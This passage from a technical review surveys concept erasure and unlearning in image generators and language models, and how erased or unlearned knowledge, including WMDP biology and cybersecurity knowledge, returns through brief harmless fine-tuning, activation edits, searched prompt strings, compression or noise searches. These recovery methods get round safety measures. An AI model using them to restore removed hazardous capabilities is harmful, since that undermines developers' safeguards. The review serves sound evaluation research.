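The most informative results from LEACE concern parts of speech, such as noun and verb, which language models use constantly. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove them at every layer of seven models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. In the 30-billion-weight LLaMA model, the error rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while removing a random set of directions of the same size had no effect. An older erasure method, SAL, raised the error to 3.16. As with clamping and fine-tuning, the model's apparent dependence on the concept varied greatly with the method, and using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate. Nearly every sentence needs grammar, so these results don't show how much erasing something as narrow as a branch of virology would affect a model's predictions.

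A narrower concept also raises a problem if it tends to occur together with something worth keeping. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied a useful label W and an unwanted label Z, each either 0 or 1. They measured the association between them as

$$\beta = \Pr[W=1 \mid Z=1] - \Pr[W=1 \mid Z=0]$$

Suppose a linear score s helps to predict W and, on average, reveals nothing about Z beyond what W already reveals. Its averages must then satisfy

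$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid Z=0] = \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid W=0]\big)$$

LEACE sets the left side to zero, so if β isn't zero, the bracket on the right must be zero. This means the score no longer helps to predict W. So if the two labels are associated, erasing Z across all the data must either destroy the linear signal for W or leave Z partly readable among examples with the same W.

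He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where W was a collapsed lung and Z was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one. After LEACE, a standard attack on the whole dataset identified tubes less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure looked successful. However, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

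Even after a concept has been perfectly erased over a whole dataset, it can sometimes be recovered by combining the representation with other information. In the simplest example, W and Z are independent coin flips, and the representation records only whether they differ. That record alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z with certainty.

He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes the unwanted signal separately within each group of W. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the linear usefulness that LEACE had lost, but it deliberately leaves whatever W reveals about Z. An engineer erasing a dangerous subject closely associated with a harmless one would face the same choice between keeping useful information and removing more of the unwanted signal.

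Erasing "virology" from a language model's activations would prevent linear predictors from detecting that a text was about viruses. But as with clamping, the facts about viruses would still be in the weights.

### How an image generator learns to avoid a concept

Image generators are a better test of removal in this respect, because researchers can check directly whether the model still produces the erased concept. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available diffusion models. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, a network uses the user's text prompt to help predict the noise in the current image, and the system subtracts some of that noise.

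Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used the model's own predictions to train it away from a concept c. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from the aim of making an image x less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with c:

$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

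Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, and η for the strength of the erasure. In terms of predicted noise ε, the training target becomes

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

where x_t is the partly noisy image at step t. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of this difference to move the picture towards the prompt, whereas ESD trains the model to subtract it. A prompt for a church then steers the picture away from churches.

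The side effects depended on which weights Gandikota and colleagues changed. One version, ESD-x, changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. It removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and barely affected other artists' styles. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, also removed aspects of his style from pictures in many other styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for concepts that should disappear whatever the prompt. They believed that erasure of this kind "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

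### Lost likelihood or lost guidance

Later experiments contradicted that claim. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways a model might fail to draw a church after the concept is erased. Its guidance may be disrupted, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches even though the model could still draw one. Or the model may have come to treat pictures of churches as unlikely, so the prompt still steers the model toward a church, but it produces a similar, more probable picture instead.

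They erased ten objects and three artistic styles, one at a time, and tested each model in several independent ways. Besides ESD, gradient ascent and task vectors, they used UCE and RECE, which directly recalculate the weights that connect words to pictures, and STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the erased concept and unrelated concepts the model was supposed to keep.

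| Method | Ordinary prompt | Inputs found by searching | Completing an image begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

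All seven methods looked successful with ordinary prompts, but their results differed sharply on the other tests. The four methods that left the concept easiest to recover also preserved unrelated concepts best.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the concept as erasure became stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute, as we would expect if the prompt still guided the model towards the nearest likely picture. ESD produced more varied images, which suggests disrupted guidance. The division isn't clean, because the task vector model resisted the search for inputs but could still fill in a recognisable missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* when given the rest.

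In this trade-off, thorough removal of a concept came with losses in unrelated concepts. The composition claim predicts damage mainly to concepts that share parts with the target, so general damage to the model is a more likely explanation than shared parts.

### Recovering erased concepts

Image generators start from random noise, and some starting noise can also still lead to a picture of an erased concept. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, took pictures of six erased concepts, including churches and parachutes, and searched for starting noise from which a model would reproduce each picture. They tested nine erasure methods and found such noise for every set of pictures, with reconstructions close to the originals.

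Their second measure was how ordinary that noise was. They compared the noise for erased pictures (E) and for unrelated reference pictures (R) with the distribution N from which the model normally draws it:

$$d = \frac{\text{distance}(E, N)}{\text{distance}(R, N)}$$

A value near 1 means the noise for erased pictures is about as typical as the noise for other pictures. Successful erasure should produce a high value, which Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate with a d of about 43. The highest value they found was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. However, their search started from the picture they wanted to recover, so the noise may have carried some of the information. The results show that the models could still produce these pictures, but not that they would generate new churches unaided.

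Brief further training can also bring erased concepts back. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five artistic styles. A classifier recognised the requested object in 74.9 percent of the original model's images. This fell to 0.5 percent after ESD, then rose to 76.7 percent after one form of brief further training. With UCE, it fell to 11.2 percent and recovered to between 49 and 58 percent, depending on the form of training.

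Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased concepts had been dormant. Their design doesn't fully establish this, because the second form of training used pictures of the erased concept and could have taught it to the model from scratch. For artistic styles, this training raised the average similarity score after ESD to 0.67, three times the original model's 0.22, so it must have added something beyond what erasure had hidden. A model that had never learned the concept would have been a useful comparison.

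When an erased concept returns without being requested, it is harder to explain the recovery as the model being taught the concept again. In one example from *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), researchers erased cars from Stable Diffusion and then trained it further. When they asked for a photo of an aeroplane, a car appeared.

Some methods resist recovery, but often because they damage the model. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, trained erased models on a few pictures of the missing concept and distinguished "short-term" forgetting, which this training quickly reverses, from "long-term" forgetting, which it does not. Their main test concept was nudity. They measured general image quality by FID, which scores how much generated images differ from real ones. The original model's FID was 17, and the two most resistant methods raised it to 129 and 233. In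 the worse case, recovery training on the single concept also brought FID down to 59, so the model had evidently lost much more than the target. A third method, MACE, was less resistant but kept FID at 18. After recovery training, it produced explicit images for 25 percent of the test prompts, compared with 68 percent for ESD.

### Concepts with several attributes

The pictures discussed so far mostly involve a single object or style. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a test that combines 79 everyday objects with up to three attributes each (size, colour and material). Each attribute has three values or can be left out, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. If an engineer erases "car", the model should also stop drawing red cars and small wooden cars, but it should still draw buses.

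Six erasure methods each fell short both at removing a concept and at preserving others. On prompts for the erased concept and its variants, accuracy fell from about 92 percent to between 23 and 35 percent. On prompts the methods should have left unaffected, it fell from 92 percent to between 53 and 68 percent. The methods most often failed to remove the variants least similar to the erased phrase, and they did the most damage to the harmless concepts most similar to it. In one example, the model still drew "a red bird" after every method had stopped it from drawing "a bird".

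Erasing a combination had the opposite problem. After the researchers erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. The models may have represented a blue couch as a combination of "blue" and "furniture", and the erasure may have weakened both, as in the calculation with blue squares. Or they may have had a separate feature for blue couches that lay close to their feature for blue chairs. Testing whether the models also got worse at drawing red chairs and blue cars would help distinguish these explanations.

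Another side effect is better evidence that models can handle the parts separately. Saha and colleagues prompted for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, for example a wooden bench and a bird. The bench disappeared and the bird became wooden. The original model misplaced attributes this way on about 35 percent of prompts, and erasure raised the rate to between 52 and 62 percent. Erasing the object evidently left the model able to apply its attribute to something else.

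These failures depend largely on wording. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) explains that methods tied to particular prompts miss related ideas expressed in different words. Adding reference pictures helps, but can also suppress unrelated things that share a shape or pose. Similarly, *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) says existing methods erase only part of a broad concept's range.

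### Damage to neighbours and broader categories

To map where the damage goes, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, chose 25 concepts in five families: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased one at a time, generated 500 images of every concept, and calculated the change

$$\Delta(e, j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j)$$

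where G₀(j) is how often the original model draws concept j recognisably and G_e(j) is how often it does so after the erasure of concept e.

Erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related ones. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, reduced the model's ability to draw the four other dog breeds but had little effect on most other concepts. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small housing for church bells), which the original model could draw only about 60 percent of the time. The model got worse at drawing both whatever the researchers erased, so a weak ability can look entangled with everything because it is fragile. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Shared features can't fully explain this asymmetry, because two concepts share the same number of features whichever one the engineer erases.

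The choice of replacement concept also mattered. Many methods train the model to respond to the erased name as if the prompt were empty. Bui and colleagues found that redirecting the name to a close relative, such as from one breed of spaniel to another, did less harm to other concepts. The model and the erased concept were the same in both cases, so some of the damage must come from the choice of replacement and not from how the model stores the concept.

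Erasing a category does not reliably erase its members. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", the models still drew bicycles and cars. In eight of their eleven categories, the members still appeared at least 79 percent of the time with every method. Erasing many members can also damage the category, as Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. Several existing methods left the model unable to draw a coherent "person" after removing 30 celebrities, or a coherent "bird" after removing many kinds of bird.

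This resembles the features version of the composition claim. Each celebrity has some identifying features and many shared with everyone else. Suppressing one face may affect the shared features only slightly, but thirty such edits affect them repeatedly. An engineer who removes a long list of dangerous topics from one science might damage the whole subject in the same way, even if each topic seemed removable when tested alone.

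Tu and colleagues tried to protect the broader category by restricting the edit. For an input h, their edited layer computes

$$o = Wh + ABh$$

where W is the original weight matrix and AB is the edit. They choose B so that it gives zero for the main directions in descriptions of the category, keep it fixed, and train only A. If h is made up of those directions, then Bh = 0 and the layer's output is unchanged. In their main comparison, a classifier still recognised the erased objects in 4 percent of images and the objects to keep in 65 percent. For MACE, the figures were 9 and 51 percent.

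The protected directions may explain less of the benefit than this suggests. Tu and colleagues scored how well pictures of the broad categories matched their descriptions. The score was 25.19 with an unrestricted edit and 26.21 with their method, but fixing B at random values still gave 26.08. So for the categories, most of the benefit came from limiting the size of the edit, although the protected directions did help the model retain more of the individual objects and celebrities. Tu and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for concepts that don't belong to a common category.

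Newer work has improved on older methods. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) erased ten concepts together from Z-Image, a more recent image generator, by redirecting each to a partner, such as cat to dog and banana to apple. General image quality stayed close to the original model's, while a comparison method only partly suppressed the concepts and greatly reduced quality. Crude tools may therefore have caused much of the collateral damage in earlier studies. However, a model that draws a dog when asked for a cat could still retain everything it needs to draw cats.

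### From pictures to knowledge in language models

The linear erasure results apply directly to language models, since the mathematics is the same for any activations and Belrose and colleagues tested the method on language models. The image results carry over less well. A text-to-image system has separate components for connecting words to pictures, and UCE and ESD-x edit only those, so it isn't surprising that the ability to draw survives. In a language model, the same layers interpret the question and produce the answer, so there is no similarly separate component to edit. The closest parallel is RMU, which scrambles activations.

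Recovering an erased concept is also easier with images, because an image counts as a church if a classifier recognises one, even if the windows are wrong. What remains after erasure might be enough to produce such an image but not to carry out a long procedure, so the image studies may overstate how easily a complex skill would return. Lu and colleagues also tested only objects and styles, and left relationships and abstract ideas for other work.

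In another respect, experiments on image generators may make removal look easier than it is. Combining "red" and "bird" takes one prompt and no reasoning, so the results are relevant to the features and weights versions of the composition claim, but barely to the facts version.

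## Relearning tests of whether knowledge was removed

Some of the training that restored erased concepts in image generators may have taught those concepts from scratch. Tests on language models have the same problem if researchers train an unlearned model on the facts it was supposed to forget.

### Training on some facts and testing others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to all the facts, then trained the model on some of them (T) and tested it on the rest (V). Since T contains no information about V, training on T can only undo whatever stopped the model from giving the answers to V. If those answers come back, they must still have been in the weights.

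Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948. If an unlearning method had completely removed the founding year, the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation. With Y as the correct answer, θ as the trained weights and U as the unlearning method, removal means

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger used accuracy on V as a stand-in:

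$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The original model gets the same training, so practice with the question format should help both models.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on random wrong answers. The facts were years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from separate subjects, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. When unlearning had reduced the model's retain accuracy by no more than 5 percent, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods. A model that only guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right, so if the original model scored 70 percent, for example, guessing would give a recovery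 rate of 36 percent, far below these results.

The researchers also made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, and relearning still recovered the forgotten years. If the facts had survived only because they were entangled with knowledge the method had to preserve, they should have disappeared once the method stopped preserving it. A method's failure to remove knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was entangled with anything else.

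To check that the test can find hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. This left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, and the test brought it back to 83 percent. The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because relearning the facts in T would not restore those in V. A high recovery rate is therefore stronger evidence that knowledge was suppressed than a low rate is that it was removed.

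Random birthdays also produced the one exception in the main experiment. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35 percent after the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31 percent after training on T, so these two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added in a late round of training are stored superficially and easier to remove. This is another reason experiments with fictitious families and authors may make removal look too easy.

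### Recovery after harmless training

The training text doesn't have to contain the forgotten facts to restore them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned models on harmless public text that was loosely related to the forgotten subject but didn't directly answer the test questions. They tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 5.9 before unlearning and between 1.1 and 2.2 after it, depending on the method. Training on the public text raised it to between 5.0 and 6.2.

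Related text might help a model work out an answer, but that is unlikely to explain another of their results. They made a model memorise passages from a Harry Potter novel, then made it forget them. General facts about the characters brought back much of the exact wording, which nobody could work out from those facts alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, similarity to the novel had fallen from 0.84 to 0.19 after gradient ascent, and it rose again to 0.78. After four other unlearning methods, it recovered to between 0.44 and 0.72.

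Hu and colleagues used lists of first names to study when this happens. The lists included the pair "Anthony Mark", and unlearning stopped the model from producing it. They then trained the model on lists that ended at "Anthony", without "Mark". If the pair had originally appeared seven times, the model eventually produced "Mark" again in every test. With three appearances it did so in 23 percent of tests, and with one it never did. So the more strongly a model associates a forbidden item with a permitted one, the more easily training on the permitted item restores the forbidden one.

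*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used harmless text separate from the hazardous material. It compared RMU and NPO with a common form of safety training that teaches a model to refuse. The original Zephyr-7B answered 64.4 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

| WMDP biology, percent correct | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
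|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning or refusal training | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After brief harmless training | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After changing only the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

RMU, an unlearning method, was easier to undo than refusal training, even though developers had turned to unlearning because refusals are easy to bypass. Longer training on harmless data restored full accuracy in all three cases.

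### Intact knowledge or repaired parts

There are two ways to explain why harmless training brings knowledge back. The knowledge may have stayed intact behind a shallow block, which the training removed. Or unlearning may have damaged general abilities that the model needs to use the knowledge, such as its grasp of biological vocabulary, and the training repaired them.

The repair explanation fits the composition claim well. If a capability consists of harmless parts, an engineer can weaken it only by damaging those parts, and anyone who repairs them for an innocent purpose also restores the capability. But repair alone doesn't prove the claim, because a model could store dangerous facts in separate weights and still need its general vocabulary to process a question about them.

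| Observation | Intact behind a block | Damaged and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Can knowledge return with no change to the weights? | Yes | No |
| Harmless knowledge of the same subject after unlearning | Mostly unaffected if the block is narrow | Damaged, and recovers together with the target |
| Internal representations after unlearning | Close to the original | Clearly altered, then move back during training |

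For the last row of their results, Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models, found a direction at each layer that seemed to account for the effect of unlearning, and removed it while the model ran, without changing its weights. This restored RMU's accuracy completely, so the knowledge must still have been intact in the weights. With NPO, it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, while training on harmless data recovered about two-thirds. NPO may have damaged some of the knowledge, or it may have blocked access to it in a way too complicated for this method to undo.

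Damage to neighbouring subjects is harder to interpret. RMU lowered scores in virology and computer security, as the repair explanation would predict. But a block that responds to anything resembling hazardous text would also lower scores in ordinary virology, even if all the knowledge remained.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared a model's internal representations before unlearning, after it and after further training. After a single request to forget a set of data, the representations stayed largely intact and the lost accuracy came back easily, which fits a shallow block. After many requests in a row, accuracy often collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set. In collapsed models that could still recover, clever prompts, worked examples and compression no longer helped, but further training restored knowledge from both sets. This fits the repair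 explanation, since only a change to the weights worked.

Some of Xu and colleagues' models never recovered, and usually these had lost their general abilities too. In only one case did they find forgetting that seemed both permanent and limited to the target. The fastest recovery came from training on the forget set itself, which weakens their evidence for repair because that training could also have taught the material again.

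### When the test teaches the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests have this flaw, even when they seem to avoid the forgotten material. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, then tested it on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so its original training data could not have included any of these authors. Its accuracy on the questions about the other authors still rose significantly. The questions must have shared patterns that help a model guess, and a researcher who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

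Prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues had used an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's accuracy to about 54 percent when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits:

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$$

Here 32,000 is roughly the number of different tokens the model can read. Specifying the answers to 55 percent of 1,300 four-option questions takes about

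$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430$$

bits, so the string could in principle contain them. The calculation shows only that there is enough room, and the search had used just six of the questions. But Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment. They made a model memorise the WMDP answers, used it to find a string, and gave that string to a copy that had not memorised them. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

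Much of the apparent recovery may also depend on the question format. With one such string, a model answered 53.9 percent of questions correctly when it chose a letter, but only 26.3 percent when it wrote out the answer. Similarly, Hu and colleagues easily restored multiple-choice accuracy after unlearning with RMU, but couldn't get the model to complete the unlearned sentences.

These objections don't affect all tests equally. Deeb and Roger's control with random birthdays addresses them directly by measuring how much a model can gain from T without any earlier knowledge of V. They had no such control for facts from the original training. On WMDP, training on T might teach a model to choose the longest option, which is often correct in the biology questions. That wouldn't help with the years of historical events, where the options are all about the same length, so the recovery of those years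 is more convincing.

Changing activations without retraining also avoids some of the problem, because it adds no new information to the weights. But researchers still have to choose the change, and they may put information into it. Łucki and colleagues' main version used the original model to choose the change, though they also developed one that didn't need the original.

### Controls that never learned the material

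The best control is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. This is too expensive for a large language model but practical for a small image classifier. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made classifiers forget unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a model can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that particular picture. Several unlearning methods left accuracy on the forgotten pictures at about 50 percent, the same as the control's. Further training on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100 percent, while the same training left the control at about 50. The unlearned models can't have learned to recognise these pictures from the retain set, since the control didn't.

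*UNO* (2025) applies the same kind of comparison to image generators, with mixed results. After unlearning a class of handwritten digits, the models recovered less of it with further training than the retrained control learned. With pictures of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control learned. Both cases would have looked like partial recovery without the control.

Jang and Lee included a retrained model among the 12 methods in their study of image classifiers. They steered activations towards the original model's features for the forgotten class, by ten times the gap between the two models. The retrained model's accuracy on pictures of birds rose from zero to between 96 and 100 percent, depending on the layer. The methods that had supposedly failed reached about the same accuracy, so high accuracy after steering is not enough to show that a method failed to remove the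 knowledge.

Jang and Lee's explanation is that retraining began from a model that had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection of pictures. The class could then be rebuilt from features that retraining never removed, much as the composition claim predicts. But the test also adds and amplifies information from the original model, so the test itself may supply the missing class. In either case, a high score doesn't show that a method did worse than retraining. The clearest sign of removal came from a method that resets some layers and trains them again. With that method, accuracy stayed at zero at every layer Jang and Lee tested.

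### Recovery through compression

Quantisation, a form of compression, can bring knowledge back without any training. It stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values for a weight within each block, so many slightly different weights become identical. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this can restore much of what a model had forgotten, to about 89 percent in one example.

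Compressing an unlearned model can bring back the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, because many unlearning methods barely change the weights. If a weight changes from 0.3002 to 0.3004 and both values round to 0.30, compression cancels the change. The compressed unlearned model is then almost identical to a compressed copy of the original. Rounding follows a fixed rule that contains no facts, so this recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights.

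In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that typical unlearning updates were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values in a 4-bit format. Compression reversed unlearning only in some cases, however, and restored much less accuracy than that gap might suggest. On WMDP biology, it raised a Llama model's accuracy from 26.0 to 31.0 percent after unlearning by gradient ascent, but had no effect on a Qwen model. After some other unlearning methods, compression slightly lowered accuracy. The largest increase was 13 points, for a Qwen model on cybersecurity questions.

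The researchers propose a method that concentrates the changes in a small part of the network and makes each one large enough to survive rounding. Compression then lowered the Llama model's biology accuracy further, from 43.0 to 39.0 percent. That is still well above guessing, so a change can survive compression without removing all of the knowledge.

An unlearned model can withstand compression and still relearn what it was trained to forget. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, compressing image classifiers did not restore their knowledge of the forgotten images, but further training on the retain set restored almost all of it.

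### How far the weights moved, and which ones

If small changes are easy to reverse, larger ones might last. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

$$\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. The researchers then designed methods to move the weights even further, for example by adding random noise to every weight and retraining on the retain set. These resisted relearning much better than older methods, but the most resistant had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

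Distance alone can mislead, since a model with randomly scrambled weights is far from the original and knows nothing. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, therefore looked at which weights had moved. They scored the importance of each weight W to the forget set as

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^{f}_{j}}{x^{r}_{j} + \epsilon}$$

where x^f and x^r measure how active the weight's input is on forget and retain data, and ε prevents division by zero. Swapping the two gives a score R for the retain set. If D holds the squared change in each weight, their measure is

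$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights, so FRAG is high when unlearning mainly changed weights that matter more to the forgotten material. Training on harmless text can barely change a weight whose input is inactive on that text, so a change that unlearning made to such a weight should last.

Across 30 unlearned models that still worked properly, the rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor would score −1. When the researchers left out models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

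That method sets the selected weights to zero. In a Qwen model, it reduced cybersecurity accuracy from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and training on harmless data did not restore it. RMU reduced accuracy only to 47.9 percent, and it then recovered to 55.2 percent. But the method also lowered MMLU from 78.8 to 66.8 percent, while RMU hardly changed it. Chen and colleagues note that nearly every weight matters to both kinds of data to some degree. This fits the composition claim as applied to weights, although their score gives some importance to any nonzero weight with an active input, whether or not the model needs it.

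Other recent methods also make recovery harder. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) alters minor components of a model's representations, and less knowledge returned on the independent-facts test even when the models had initially forgotten equally well. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) restricts changes to parts of the model that causally contribute to the target knowledge. This delayed recovery but did not prevent it, and the researchers claim only that the method increases resistance to relearning, not that it deletes the knowledge.

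*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) has some of the best evidence that removal is possible. After a model had forgotten facts about five topics, the researchers retrained it on two of them and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly, and 9 after much longer training. Compressing the model to 4 bits restored none of the forgotten facts. However, when a version with less unlearning was trained on harmless data, its accuracy rose to 58 percent, so the result depended on how thoroughly the researchers applied the method.

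A model may also recover little accuracy in a relearning test because it no longer works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining a Llama model after unlearning with RMU raised its accuracy by 27 percentage points. Some other models recovered very little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

### Why the test is harder to apply to capabilities

The cleanest of these experiments used separate facts or pictures. Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't cover a capability such as programming, because programming is hard to divide into parts that can be learned largely independently. For example, someone who practises loops will also get better at sorting a list.

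Relearning tests are harder to interpret if a dangerous capability consists of harmless parts, because training on harmless material can then build the capability through ordinary learning, even in a model that kept no trace of it. Its return would not show that unlearning had failed. Researchers would need a control that never had the capability, perhaps a model trained on filtered data. If the unlearned model learned no faster than the control, there would be no sign of leftover knowledge, but anyone who could train the model could still restore the capability.

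## Why unlearning damages neighbouring knowledge

Harmless training might restore forgotten knowledge by repairing general abilities that unlearning had damaged. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, propose an explanation for that damage. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact itself, its understanding of the word "capital", or its tendency to follow "is" with an answer. Ordinary unlearning doesn't specifically target the fact, so it weakens all three to some extent.

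### From Paris to Madrid

To see how far the damage would spread, Sondej and Yang calculated the change to the weights of Llama-3.2-1B that would make "Paris" less likely as the capital of France, and the change that would make "Madrid" less likely after "The capital of Spain is". The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Sondej and Yang describe this as unlearning the Spanish fact 84 percent as strongly as the French one.

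A little calculus explains the conversion. Let g_F and g_S be the directions in which the weights must move to raise the model's error on the French and Spanish facts fastest. A small step along g_F raises both errors, in the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta L_S}{\Delta L_F} \approx \frac{g_F \cdot g_S}{\|g_F\|^2} = \frac{\|g_S\|}{\|g_F\|}\cos(g_F, g_S)$$

If the two directions have the same length, the ratio equals the cosine. The 84 percent therefore applies to the first small step of unlearning, not to the share of questions about Madrid that a fully unlearned model would get wrong.

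The two changes are so similar because of how a layer's weights are updated. For a single token, the update is the activation a entering the layer multiplied by the gradient δ, which indicates how the layer's output should change. The similarity of two such updates is then

$$\cos(\Delta W_F, \Delta W_S) = \cos(a_F, a_S)\,\cos(\delta_F, \delta_S)$$

Cosines of 0.93 and 0.90, for example, would multiply to 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that the activations were very similar across different facts, and the gradients somewhat less so. Most of the layer's input just before "Paris" would also be present just before "Madrid".

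Some of what the two sentences share is wording, not knowledge of geography, as other comparisons with the French fact suggest.

| Compared with "The capital of France is Paris" | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The French fact in German | 54% |
| The French fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The French fact in Russian | 16% |
| The French fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
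| The library is quiet | −1% |

The fact about France overlapped far more with a different fact in the same English sentence pattern than with the same fact in Russian. The 84 percent overlap is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge about France and Spain has in common. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, since false statements hardly overlapped with the fact about France.

Many unlearning methods add to the problem by penalising every word of the text to be forgotten. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes the collapse of over-trained models to this penalty, which also falls on common words such as "get" and "did". Sondej and Yang penalised only the answer, "Paris", but the overlap with Madrid was still large.

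### Small losses and reversible forgetting

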